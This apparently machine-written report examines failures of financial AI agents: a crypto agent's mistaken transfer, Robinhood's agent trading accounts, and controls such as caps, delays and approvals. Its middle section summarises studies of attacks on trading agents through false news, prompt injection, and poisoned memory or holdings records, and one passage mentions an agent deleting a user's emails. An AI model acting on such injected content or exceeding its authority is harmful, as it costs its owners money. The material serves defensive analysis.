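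*Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) puts more of the blame on AI, but its title overstates AI's role. ("Vibe coding" means having an AI write software from plain-language requests.) The engineer whose computer the intruders infected in June was trying to install an AI coding assistant, but the tampered download was an ordinary developer tool that many programmers use for other purposes. Binance caught that infection, and although the intruders learned useful names from it, they still needed the fake job offer to get back in.

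Segal also argues that companies should promise in advance not to punish employees who report suspected fake job interviews. This recommendation has nothing to do with AI but may matter more. To report such an interview, an engineer has to admit to looking for another job on a company computer. Segal has no evidence that this kept anyone at Binance from coming forward, but more than four weeks passed between the September interviews and the theft, which was enough time for an early report to have made a difference.

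### Caps, delays and second approvals

Nobody can recall a confirmed transfer, so the useful controls act before the wallet signs. Chloe reports that some developers are exploring a setup in which an agent makes small payments alone, while larger ones require a second signature or a set waiting period. Truth Terminal, an earlier agent with about $1 million in assets, had a similar gatekeeping step in its 2024 design.

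A spending cap would have worked best for Lobstar Wilde. With a limit of $500 per transfer, the agent could have made all its usual gifts but not the one that emptied the wallet. It would have needed a daily limit too, because it could still have sent $441,000 by repeating the error in 882 payments of $500. A dollar limit also depends on a reliable price, which a token created days earlier may not have. Pash could instead have limited the agent to 1% of its tokens per day, which would have kept the loss to about 524,000 tokens, worth between $2,500 and $4,400 on paper.

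The cap has to be a hard limit. Pash instructed the agent to make no mistakes, but it still made one, and an agent with its own signing key can send the whole balance whatever its instructions say. A broker that holds its customers' money, such as Robinhood, can enforce a spending limit on an agent's account.

Caps are harder to set at an exchange, which has to make huge payments every day. If Binance had limited its hot wallets to a total of $100 million an hour, the thieves would have taken about $385 million in 231 minutes, nearly $6 billion less than they did. But the $4.72 billion that customers withdrew afterwards would have taken at least 47 hours to pay out, and nervous customers may take a queue as a sign that the exchange has run out of money. The limit would also have had to apply inside the signing service or somewhere else the intruders could not reach, because a cap in the normal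 withdrawal system would not have stopped transfers that bypassed it.

A delay prevents a loss only if

delay > time to notice + time to cancel

Pash learned of the mistake when people started tagging him online, after the transfer was public. People would not have noticed a pending transfer, so he would have needed an alert. He also could not count on seeing an alert quickly. Earlier that day, he had woken to find that his agent had been stuck for more than six hours, so a one-hour delay might have ended while he was asleep. A full day's delay would have been safer and caused almost no inconvenience, because a gift of that size is not urgent.

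Binance noticed the transfers quickly but did not finish revoking the intruders' permission on one of the wallets until 00:10, about four hours after the first transfer. A one-hour delay would probably not have stopped the transfers from that wallet unless staff had already prepared and practised a way to cancel them. A six-hour delay would have been long enough, provided the intruders could not switch it off. Customers would dislike waiting six hours for every withdrawal, so an exchange might delay only very large transfers or those to addresses it has never paid before. Thieves would respond by splitting the money into smaller amounts, so the exchange would also need to cap the total.

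A second approval would almost certainly have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens. Anyone who saw a request for $320 next to a payment of $441,000 would have refused the payment, as long as the screen showed its value in dollars, not just in tokens. Asking Pash to approve every small gift would have been a mistake, because he would soon have approved them by reflex. A second language model would be a weaker check if it read the same incomplete history and accepted the same wrong balance. A few lines of ordinary code that compared the payment with the amount requested would have been enough to catch this error.

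The value of a second approval at Binance depends on how separate the two approvers are. Suppose intruders have a 10% chance of controlling any one approver's computer. Their chance of controlling both is 1% if the computers are independent, but 5% if getting into the first raises the chance of getting into the second to 50%. The Binance intruders used one engineer's computer to reach two colleagues, so a second approver on the same team would have added less protection than an independent one.

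Binance already split transfer signing across several parts of its system so that no single key could move the money. This protects against someone who steals one part of the key, but not against someone who gets into the service that asks all the parts to sign. It also slowed the response, because no single key could cancel the intruders' permission. A stronger check would require someone outside the wallet team to approve any very large transfer before the system signs it, using a separate device that shows the real amount and destination.

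## Robinhood's brokerage accounts for AI agents

Unlike Lobstar Wilde, which controlled its own wallet, an agent that trades through a broker can use only the money the broker lets it use. On 27 May 2026 the American broker Robinhood opened its platform to AI agents. According to Robinhood (2026), customers can connect an outside agent to a separate account that holds only the money they deposit there. The agent can read balances and place share orders, with or without the customer approving each one. A related product gives an agent a virtual credit card. The Next Web's *Robinhood is letting AI agents trade stocks and spend money* calls the company the first major retail brokerage to open both trading and spending to autonomous software.

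### From instruction to order

Robinhood lets agents trade through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. Each service gives the agent a list of tools and the inputs each one requires. The model outputs a request to use a tool, and the program running the model sends it to the service. The service carries out the request and returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next step. Many AI companies support MCP, so customers can connect Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and others in much the same way.

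Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives a sample instruction: buy $100 of the stock ROAR every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. Suppose ROAR closed at $50 yesterday and now trades at $48.90, a fall of 2.2%. With the tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, the agent could proceed like this:

1. It requests the current price and yesterday's close, and calculates the fall.
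2. It checks that the account has $100 available and that Robinhood trades fractions of this stock, because $100 buys about 2.04 shares.
3. It asks Robinhood to simulate the order and return any warnings.
4. If the customer wants to approve trades, it shows them the order and waits.
5. It places the order, and Robinhood notifies the customer of the trade.
6. It looks up the order's status to confirm that the purchase went through.

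The price may still be down 2.2% a minute after the first purchase, and an agent that checks every minute could read even this simple rule as an instruction to buy again. If it kept doing so, it would put $5,000 into ROAR in 50 minutes. An insulin pump avoids the same mistake by reducing each new dose to account for insulin still active from earlier ones. The trading agent could look up its earlier orders, but the instruction doesn't require it to.

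### What each safeguard catches

| Safeguard | Failures it stops | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Trades with the customer's other money | Bad or manipulated trades with the deposit |
| Notification of each trade | None, because it only reports trades afterwards | Errors that repeat faster than the customer reads |
| Approval before each trade | Errors that the customer recognises | Errors that look sensible, and everything if it is off |
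| Disconnect button | Further orders | Trades already made |
| Card spending limit | Spending above the limit | Wrong or fraudulent purchases below it |
| Approval of card purchases | Purchases that the customer recognises as wrong | A convincing fake shop |

The agent can trade only in a separate account, which protects the customer's money better than their information. Once connected, it can read data on all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, holdings and past transactions. Someone who planted instructions on a web page could therefore try to make the agent reveal what the customer has in the other accounts, although it couldn't trade in them.

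Stealing the deposit would be harder, because Robinhood's early list of tools includes none that sends money out of the account. An attacker would have to profit indirectly, for example by tricking agents into buying a stock that the attacker wants to sell.

Customer approval is a weaker safeguard when it depends on the agent asking for it. Robinhood says outside agents will preview orders "when appropriate", and warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. An outside agent that asks first only because its owner told it to may lose that instruction, as the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails did. Robinhood's own in-app agents, announced in September, have an approval setting that is on by default. But the company also advertises strategies that run while the customer sleeps, and customers have to turn approval off for those trades to go through overnight.

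The disconnect button may not cancel orders the agent has already submitted. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the in-app agent before its release, says that disabling the agent doesn't cancel them. Customers' terms may differ, but an order to buy at the market price usually goes through before anyone could cancel it. After disconnecting, the customer still owns whatever the agent bought.

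The credit card's spending limit works like the separate account. The agent gets a virtual card number, not the main one, and only the customer can change the limit. An agent with a $300 limit can still spend $300 on counterfeit trainers. Robinhood says its support staff can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. This may get the money back, but it doesn't prevent the purchase.

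### A $5,000 account

Suppose a customer with $80,000 at Robinhood puts $5,000 into the agent's account and doesn't let the agent borrow. The agent can't use the other $75,000, so the most it can lose by trading is about 6% of the customer's money. This limit doesn't affect how likely the agent is to lose the $5,000.

| Invented case | Left in the account | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent puts everything into one stock, which falls 40% | $3,000 | $2,000 |
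| It buys and sells its whole balance 400 times, at a cost of 0.1% each time | $3,350 | $1,650 |
| It believes a false takeover rumour and buys at $2.50 a share, and the price returns to $1 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| It borrows another $5,000, and its shares fall 60% before the broker can sell them | −$1,000 | $6,000 |

In the second case, the cost comes from the small gap between buying and selling prices, which traders pay even if the broker charges no commission. Each purchase and sale costs $5 or less, so none of the 800 notifications would look alarming. In the third, the notification would show an ordinary purchase of 2,000 shares, and approval would help only if the customer doubted the rumour.

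The cap does not hold for an account opened for borrowing, which the employee-testing terms warn can lose more than the initial investment. A customer who adds money after a loss also raises the cap. Someone who deposits $5,000, loses $3,000 and replaces it has put $8,000 at risk.

### Changes since May

At launch, agents could only buy shares and sell shares already in the account. According to a guide from the comparison site Finder, they can now trade stocks, options and crypto, but not yet futures or event contracts, which pay out if a specified event happens. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell at a set price until a certain date, and it can lose all its value in days even if the underlying company remains sound. Robinhood warns that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment, so in those cases the deposit would not cap the loss.

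In September, Robinhood (2026) announced agents that are built into its app and need no outside connection. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. Robinhood said agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. With 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 uses per account each day, though many may be price requests rather than trades.

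The company also plans to sell agents extra sources of data, including one that tracks stories about stocks as they spread on social media. This source might help an agent recognise hype, but it also opens a direct route for information injection into software that can trade. A planned feature called Loops will repeat an instruction around the clock, which would make a misread instruction more expensive.

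Much of the visible competition is in payments. The Next Web reports that Stripe, Google, Mastercard and Amazon have launched or announced ways for agents to buy things. When Robinhood's service launched, ChatGPT's new financial features could read a customer's accounts but couldn't trade, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

No serious loss or security breach involving Robinhood's agentic accounts appears to be on public record. Finder's *What happens to your money* (August 2026), an article about who pays for an AI trading agent's mistakes, cites a bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip. The bot appears to be Lobstar Wilde, which had no connection with Robinhood.

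The clean record is mildly reassuring, since a fault that emptied thousands of accounts would have been hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence against smaller failures, because a customer who loses $1,650 may blame the market. One who complains may end up in private arbitration, which the employee-testing terms require for disputes.

### Who pays for a bad trade

Under Robinhood's terms, customers "assume all risk" for the orders their agents place, and Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses from the agents' decisions. It also says that it does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit outside agents. In Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, a Robinhood spokesperson said that customers are solely responsible for how their agents are built and what those agents do.

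This is easy to defend when the agent follows a customer's foolish instruction, but harder when it misreads a sensible one. As with medical AI, the developer can fix such a fault and the user can't, and here the broker could also refuse suspicious orders. Robinhood can reply that it didn't choose the outside agent, but that argument is weaker for its in-app agents, because Robinhood selects the available models and builds their tools. Even so, the employee-testing terms made the tester responsible for the resulting trades, including any unintended market manipulation.

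### What the regulators have said

A contract can settle whether Robinhood or its customer pays, but it can't cancel the broker's legal duties. Rule 3110 of FINRA, the industry body that regulates US brokers, requires each firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA's *GenAI: Continuing and Emerging Trends*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority the user meant to give them, or take steps that are hard to trace afterwards. It suggested that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, record and restrict its actions, and decide where a person should check it.

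These are suggestions, and *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA article by Ruppert, states that it creates no new requirements. The article lists trade-execution agents among the types firms are beginning to explore, but both documents came out before Robinhood's launch and deal mainly with agents that firms use themselves. A broker that says it doesn't supervise its customers' agents may still meet Rule 3110 if it supervises the orders they send, and the Market Access Rule already requires checks on orders before they reach an exchange. The Next Web treats it as an open question whether autonomous trading for individual investors satisfies the two rules.

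Shortly before the launch, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate which models they use. His remarks are consistent with the earlier view of the law firm Debevoise, in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), that existing duties apply fully to agentic AI.

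Atkins's principle is hard to apply when customers connect their own AI agents. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, points out that the broker supplies the account, a developer supplies the model, and the customer connects them, so it is unclear who "deployed" the tool. If responsibility depends on deployment, Robinhood looks much more responsible for its in-app agents than for a copy of Claude that a customer connects.

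In June, House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions covering this problem and correlated trading. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked about prompt injection, whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations, what liability AI developers bear, and whether the SEC had required limits on deposits or order sizes. They requested answers by 31 July, but the SEC does not appear to have replied publicly. The blog notes that agencies often answer letters from the minority party late or never, so the lack of a reply is weak evidence of the SEC's views.

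### Where the law is unsettled

Lawyers at Husch Blackwell write on LexBlog that an agent that recommends or makes trades for an individual may be giving investment advice, which the law regulates. In that case, they say, it is unclear whether the legal adviser is the developer, the platform, or the company that licenses the agent to users. They also consider it unclear whether firms that build the systems carrying an agent's orders to the market meet the legal definition of a broker.

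Laws against manipulation are also hard to apply because many depend on intent. Navinder Singh Sarao clearly intended to deceive other traders when he spoofed the E-mini market. But an agent told only to get good prices might discover that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them moves the market in its favour. Its owner might not know about this, and no court has settled whether software can have the required intent. Regulators have held firms responsible for their trading algorithms, but the lawyers doubt that those cases settle the question for an agent that chooses its own tactics.

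### Escrow, collateral and insurance

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a payment system called the Agentic Risk Standard, which would pay customers back without first settling who was at fault. Some of them work for companies that build services for agents' transactions, so they have a commercial interest in the proposal. One of them, Chandler Fang of t54.ai, told Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, that the financial system currently has no option except to pass all liability back to a human.

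In one example, Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a $2 fee. A third party holds the fee in escrow until the job is done. An underwriter, which works like an insurer, charges Andy a $0.20 premium and requires the agent's provider to put up $1 as collateral. The agent receives the $10 only after that. If the bank's receipt shows that the exchange went as agreed, the provider gets the fee and its collateral back. If the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the policy covers, Andy gets his fee back and a payout of up to $10, of which $1 comes from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter.

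The premium follows from

premium = estimated chance of failure × (money at risk − collateral) × (1 + markup)

In Andy's case, the underwriter breaks even if 0.20 / 9, or about 2.2%, of such jobs end in total loss. If 5% do, it loses an average of $0.25 per job.

Hua and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and added no markup, about 45% of users bought cover and total user losses fell by 61%. The underwriter lost $1,412, but with a 10% markup it made $3,419. With a 100% markup, only 13% of users bought cover, and user losses fell by 24%. Requiring collateral also prevented some failures, because some providers refused to post it and the users then cancelled the jobs.

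The 61% figure overstates the scheme's benefit to users because it counts only the money agents lost and leaves out the premiums. Without a markup, users as a group pay about as much in premiums as they get back from the underwriter. They still gain from the collateral, the cancelled jobs and the exchange of a rare large loss for a small regular cost.

The underwriter's $1,412 loss was bad luck in the simulation, because by the formula a premium without a markup breaks even on average. The loss shows why an insurer needs reserves or a markup.

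Wrong estimates of risk did far more damage. When the underwriter mistook every dangerous job for a safe one, premiums looked cheap, 82% of users bought coverage, and the underwriter lost $67,483. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that estimating risk is the main obstacle, and they did not base their failure rates on real agents.

The simulation also treats failures as independent, which is doubtful when thousands of customers use the same model. An underwriter that insured 10,000 accounts of $5,000 each and expected 1% of them to lose all their money would expect to pay $500,000. If a faulty model update emptied half of the accounts at once, the underwriter would owe $25 million.

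A policy also needs a definition of failure, which can be difficult to write for share trading. An evaluator could check Robinhood's records to see whether an agent bought $100 of ROAR once or 50 times. But if the customer only asked the agent to pick good investments, a loss could be an error or bad luck, and it could take decades to tell which from returns alone.

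## Experiments that attack trading agents

Underwriters who insure trading agents have to estimate how often the agents will fail, but nobody has published a failure rate for agents under attack in live markets. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers attack trading agents using past prices or a simulated market instead of real money. Four studies published between December 2025 and October 2026 cover most of the ways to attack an agent. All four found that false information can change what an agent trades, but the changed trades often cost the account's owner little and sometimes make money.

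### The parts an attacker can reach

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) divides a language-model trading agent into four parts: market information, strategy, records of holdings and past trades, and the tools that place orders. When several models share the work, an attacker can also target the messages they send each other.

| Part | What an attacker changes | Access the attacker needs |
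|---|---|---|
| Market data and news | Headlines, social posts or prices | A public account for posts, control of a data service for prices |
| Instructions | The agent's goals and rules | The operator's system, or prompt injection through something the agent reads |
| Memory and recorded holdings | Notes from earlier sessions, or the list of shares owned | Usually the operator's files |
| Other agents | Reports that one model passes to the next | Control of one agent, or of what it reads |
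| Order tools | Orders on their way to the broker | The tool, or the connection to it |

None of the four studies measured an attack on the order tools themselves.

Wang and Saxena found several of these openings in the published code of seven academic trading agents. Four saved notes or documents to disk and later reused them without checking the contents. Two ran model-written code directly on the operator's computer, so a planted headline could cause an attacker's code to run there. Another system sent each of its agents' forum posts to all the others without filtering them.

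### False records and altered instructions

Yan and colleagues gave each agent $5,000 in simulated money and replayed the prices of about 100 large Nasdaq stocks for October 2025. They tested what they call adaptive agents, which chose their own tools and steps, and procedural agents, which always analysed, decided and placed orders in the same sequence. They don't name the language model. Each attack changed only one part of the agent.

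| What the attack changed | Adaptive agent's return, clean → attacked | Procedural agent's return, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| News | 11.6% → 5.3% | no matching clean run → 5.8% |
| Instructions | 7.8% → 0.9% | 0.9% → 0.6% |
| Memory of past trades | 7.8% → 1.9% | 1.0% → −0.2% |
| Reported holdings | 7.8% → 9.8% | 0.9% → −61.0% |

The 61% loss came from a false list of holdings. The procedural agent's records always showed that it owned shares, so it kept selling them. The test allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later, so each extra sale became a bet against a rising market. The adaptive agent's records had the opposite error, always showing that it owned none of a particular stock. It kept buying, and because the stock rose, the agent made more money than it did without the attack.

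A correct record of the trades existed throughout, as it did for Lobstar Wilde. Comparing the agent's list with that record before each order would have exposed both attacks. A broker would probably also have stopped the first attack, because the agent's average position was more than six times its account size.

In another test, Yan and colleagues took over the service that supplied prices and posts. The adaptive agent bought two stocks at falsely low prices and sold them the next day at what looked like a large profit. On the third day it did nothing, because it wrongly counted shares it had already sold.

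Yan and colleagues conclude that a fixed sequence of steps gives some protection against fake news, but the evidence is thin. They report no clean run with news for the procedural agent, and its clean returns in the other tests were about 1%, far below the 5.8% it earned with fake news.

### False news

Information injection needs much less access, since anyone can publish a false story. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) built a simple agent on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave it prices, indicators and news for 15 US stocks. They recorded its decision, added one false item, and counted the attack as successful if the action or the number of shares changed. As a check, they reran the agent 150 times with no false item, and its decision never changed.

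False news changed 62% of decisions in 3,750 runs. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed only 14% in 3,000 runs, or 16% excluding attacks on tools the agent didn't have. The agent could act on a false story while still following its instructions to act on news, but the override text required it to abandon them.

The choice of stock mattered more than the type of false content. The attacks' success rate ranged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, partly because the agent was easier to sway when it had been about to do nothing. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed did not protect the agent, but stories about a different company changed only 7% of its decisions.

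Models newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, have the same weakness. In their earlier study, Wang and Saxena told three 2026 models that they held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon, then showed them an unsourced report of an accounting investigation. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole position.

The researchers also replayed hoaxes that had moved real markets. In 2000, a fake press release cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes. All three models sold every time they were shown a version of it. DeepSeek and Gemini also sold at least 90% of the time on two other hoaxes: a 2013 post from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account and a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on those two, and 307 of those replies said that the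 story needed confirmation.

Gemini sold 28% of the time when the 2013 post named Barack Obama, as the original did, and most of its other replies mentioned the hack or called the story a hoax. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold 96% of the time. A model can therefore pass a test on a famous hoax because the hoax was in its training data, which would not help it recognize a new one.

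### Why filters miss false news

A false report that a chief executive has resigned contains no instructions for a filter to catch. It has the same form as a true report, so the text alone can't show whether the resignation happened.

Suppose 1,000 urgent reports about executives arrive and ten are false. A filter that reads only the text and can't tell true reports from false ones has to block about 80% of them to catch eight of the false ones, which also blocks 792 true reports. The agent would then miss most of the news it was built to trade on.

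Removing the surface signs that make a report look credible cut the success rate of one false story from 100% to zero, although the claim stayed the same. But genuine breaking news has the same signs, so a filter that removed them would also weaken the agent's response to real events.

A better check uses something outside the text, such as the publisher's identity, a second independent source or the behaviour of the share price. The publisher's identity is weak evidence on its own, because every hoax in the replay test had come through a channel that looked trustworthy, such as a hacked news account or a press-release service. Checking the source's name would probably have caught none of them.

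### Teams of agents

Many trading systems divide the work among several models, in the hope that one will catch another's mistakes. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked four roles in such a team. Analysts read the news and social media, researchers argued for and against buying, a trader proposed a decision, and a risk manager made the final one. The team ran on GPT-4.1 and traded bitcoin and four technology stocks over 61 trading days in early 2026.

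In this study, an attack succeeded if it produced the decision the attacker wanted on a day when the team would otherwise have decided something else. The last column gives the average effect of one attempt on a $100,000 account.

| Role attacked | Attack | Success when aiming for a sale | Success when aiming for a purchase | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles | 22% | 19% | +$4 |
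| Social-media analyst | Hidden instructions in posts | 30% | 24% | −$30 |
| Researcher | One-sided arguments | 42% | 53% | −$60 |
| Trader | Reversed goal | 18% | 14% | +$40 |
| Risk manager | False authority to suspend controls | 96% | 99% | −$43 |

Na and colleagues warn against ranking the roles by how exposed they look, although the risk manager looks by far the most exposed. The attack on the risk manager required access to the text it received inside the system, whereas anyone can publish a false article. The risk manager also made the final decision, so no later agent could catch its error. The trader acted one step earlier and was among the hardest to exploit, possibly because the risk manager rejected its bad proposals.

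A higher attack success rate did not necessarily mean larger losses. The simulated account was always either fully invested or fully in cash, so a false "buy" changed nothing if the account already held the asset. A typical successful attack on the risk manager had a $0 effect on the account.

The studies agree that a team can resist false information better than a single agent. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) fed negative posts about Apple to agents running GPT-4o-mini, using data from November 2021. When 15% of the posts that the agents read were false, a single agent's return for the month fell by 5.2 percentage points, while the return of a team with three analysts and a coordinator fell by only 0.6 points. Na and colleagues, using GPT-4.1, got a single agent to buy on 70% of the days they tried, and teams on 29% to 48%.

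Two studies reached different conclusions about which team designs best resist attack. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena used false news to change 75% of a single agent's decisions on eight stocks. This fell to 9% when three analysts reported to a model that combined their views before a trader acted, but stayed at 74% when the analysts debated. Na and colleagues found that sending three reports to one decision-maker was on average the most exposed design, while letting GPT-4.1 analysts revise their reports after reading each other's was one of the safer ones. One likely reason for the difference is that all of Wang and Saxena's analysts read the same false story, so debating led them to agree on it. Na and colleagues corrupted what one analyst read, so the other two could correct it.

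When a team decides by majority vote, an attack's success depends heavily on how the other members vote. With GPT-4.1, one corrupted source caused a voting team to sell under 2% of the time, but false news caused it to buy 44% of the time. On many days an honest analyst already favoured buying, so the corrupted analyst's vote completed a majority of the three. When the attack reached two of the three analysts, its success rate rose to 69%.

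The studies also disagree about how well hidden instructions work compared with false news. Na and colleagues had slightly more success with hidden instructions than with false articles, though the difference could be chance. Wang and Saxena found false news more than four times as effective as hidden instructions. The two teams used different instructions, models and definitions of success, and their results do not show that trading agents are safe from prompt injection.

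### A $10,000 account

*Fake News, Real Crashes* also includes a two-month test in dollars. Wang and Saxena gave the single agent $10,000, let it borrow another $10,000, and kept feeding it false news about one stock. False good news led it to hold about $16,000 of shares at a time, so

change in account = $16,000 × change in share price

A 10% fall would cost the owner $1,600, or 16% of their money, and a 10% rise would earn the same amount. The table compares the agent's final balance with that of the same agent reading clean news.

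| Stock | False good news | False bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

False bad news about Alphabet cost the owner 7.8% of the original $10,000 because it kept the agent out of a rising stock. False good news made money on average, but much of the gain came from Micron. The average for the other five stocks was $590. The gains came with far more risk. The Microsoft account finished $503 ahead, but its largest fall from a peak was 16.7 percentage points (roughly $1,700) worse than without the attack. If the shares had dropped 20% instead of rising, a $16,000 position would have lost $3,200.

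A single false post changed the final balance by only $30 to $125 on average. The poster earns nothing unless they trade the stock themselves.

### Many accounts at once

One account's order won't move a large company's share price, but thousands of agents may read the same story and trade on it. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a false report of an accounting investigation lowered the price by only 0.1% when no agents were trading. With 100 agents following DeepSeek's decisions, the report caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. With 200 agents it did so in 92% of runs, and with 300 in all of them. The agents sold their whole positions within four minutes, faster than other traders could buy. In runs with 400 agents, the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

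The shared four-minute cycle exaggerates the danger, because real agents don't run on the same schedule. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs. With 600 agents, the figure was back up to 97%.

### Defences and what they cost

Three of the controls Wang and Saxena tested work outside the language model. A fast halt freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. Hard limits cap each agent's position and stop it from trading after a 3% loss. A second-source rule keeps an agent from acting on a headline that only one source has reported. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

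| Controls | After the false headline | During a crash like 2010's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 9.2% |

With either the halt or the limits in place, the 2010-sized crash reached 9.2%, the same as without agents. The second-source rule had no effect on that crash because no headline was involved. The rule also fails if one outlet copies another. When false confirmation reached half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. Exchange price bands never triggered a pause after the false headline.

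These controls had only small drawbacks in the simulation. In a calm hour, the fast halt stopped DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini agents 2.4 times. The halt and limits together more than halved the Gemini agents' trading, but doubling the position cap restored it. The controls helped even when bad news was true. After a real 8% fall in the stock's value, unrestricted agents sold too cheaply, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who held the stock. Waiting for a second source would also delay trades on true news, but the simulation does not model this delay.

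Changes to the agent itself gave patchier protection:

- Setting the GPT-4o-mini agent to trade conservatively cut the success of false news to 28%, compared with 55% at its medium setting. All of the protection was on stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone. On the two that it was about to buy, success stayed at 70%.
- Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o cut success on the strongest attacks from 65% to 44%. GPT-5, a later reasoning model, did no better, at 45%.
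- Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, gave a bitcoin-trading agent evidence from past prices to compare with the news. Subtle misinformation then changed 18% of its decisions instead of 27%. Both percentages would fit a test of 60 decisions, in which case the improvement is five decisions and could easily be chance.

Hardly anyone has measured how such changes affect profits, though Na and colleagues come closest. Without an attack, the majority-voting team beat buying and holding the same assets by 12.3 percentage points, more than any other design, so voting did not visibly reduce profits. Under attack, it lost almost all of that lead. The team with a single decision-maker led by only 5.4 points without an attack, but kept between 1.4 and 3.9 points of its lead under attack.

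The bluntest defence against fake news is to cut off the agent's news feed. In the TradeTrap test, the adaptive agent earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with real news and 5.3% with fake news. The test covered only one month, so these returns may not be typical. If they are, the agent would earn more with news unless attackers controlled the feed more than about 60% of the time, and most owners would lose more by cutting off the news than they would from the attacks this prevents. Reading news also doubled the agent's volatility, so a cautious owner might still prefer to do without it.

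### How far the results carry over

The success rates assume that the false item reaches the agent. In practice,

chance that a post works = chance that the agent reads it × chance that it changes the decision

If an agent's feed picks up one in every 100 false posts, a 62% success rate falls to about 0.6% per false post. But posting is almost free, so an attacker can keep trying. The attacks on memory, holdings and the risk manager require internal access to the operator's system, and an intruder with that much access might place orders directly instead.

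The tests were also short. The 62% figure comes from decisions on a single trading day, so all 15 stocks shared the same market conditions. Yan and colleagues' returns cover one month, which is far too short to distinguish an attack that costs a few percentage points from bad luck. The 61% loss is an exception because its cause is visible in the trades. Na and colleagues reran part of their experiment three times and got success rates that differed by about four points on average, so only their large gaps are reliable. They also chose dates after the models' training data ended, whereas Sua and colleagues used 2021 prices, which may have been in GPT-4o-mini's training data.

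Experiments that leave out trading costs probably understate the harm from some attacks. Yan and colleagues charged no fees in a test where altered instructions raised the adaptive agent's trades from 47 to 391. If each trade had cost $1, the attacked agent would have paid $391, turning its 0.9% gain into a loss of about 7%. Without the attack, the agent would have paid $47 and still earned nearly 7%. The attack would therefore have lowered the agent's return by about 14 percentage points, rather than the 7 measured without fees.

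None of the studies tested the strongest models available by late 2026, though the age of the models matters less than it might seem. How researchers present an attack can also hide a weakness. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when Wang and Saxena marked the false item as adversarial, but changed it 46% of the time when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline. The main 62% result used marked items, so GPT-4o-mini may be even easier to mislead in practice than that result suggests.

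A more important difference is that their agent had no tools. It couldn't search for a second report or check the company's website before trading, as many live agents can. When Luna held its shares and wrote that a story needed confirmation, it had no way to get any. An agent with web search might find that no one else had reported the story, or find copies of the same hoax.

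## Why failures provoke public backlash, and when they do not

The attacks on trading agents took place in simulations, so they gave the public nothing to object to. A failure that hurts someone in the real world might. The usual argument that such failures will turn people against autonomous agents has four steps:

1. An agent fails where people can see it.
2. People blame the technology, not just the product that failed.
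3. Trust falls, and people avoid similar products.
4. Regulators, courts or companies restrict the technology.

The chance that one failure goes all the way is the product of four probabilities, each assuming that the previous step happened:

chance of backlash = P(seen) × P(technology blamed) × P(trust falls) × P(restrictions)

If each of the four steps had a 70% probability, the product would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. So a typical failure can lead to no restrictions even when every step is likely. But with five independent failures, the chance that at least one leads to restrictions would be about 75%. These figures are invented, and the evidence for the steps is uneven.

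### Dread and novelty

*Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in Science by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes studies in which people rated 81 hazards on characteristics such as how new, controllable or deadly they seemed. Two factors accounted for most of the differences between hazards. The first, which Slovic called "dread", is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfair in whom they endanger. The second, "unknown" risk, is high for hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

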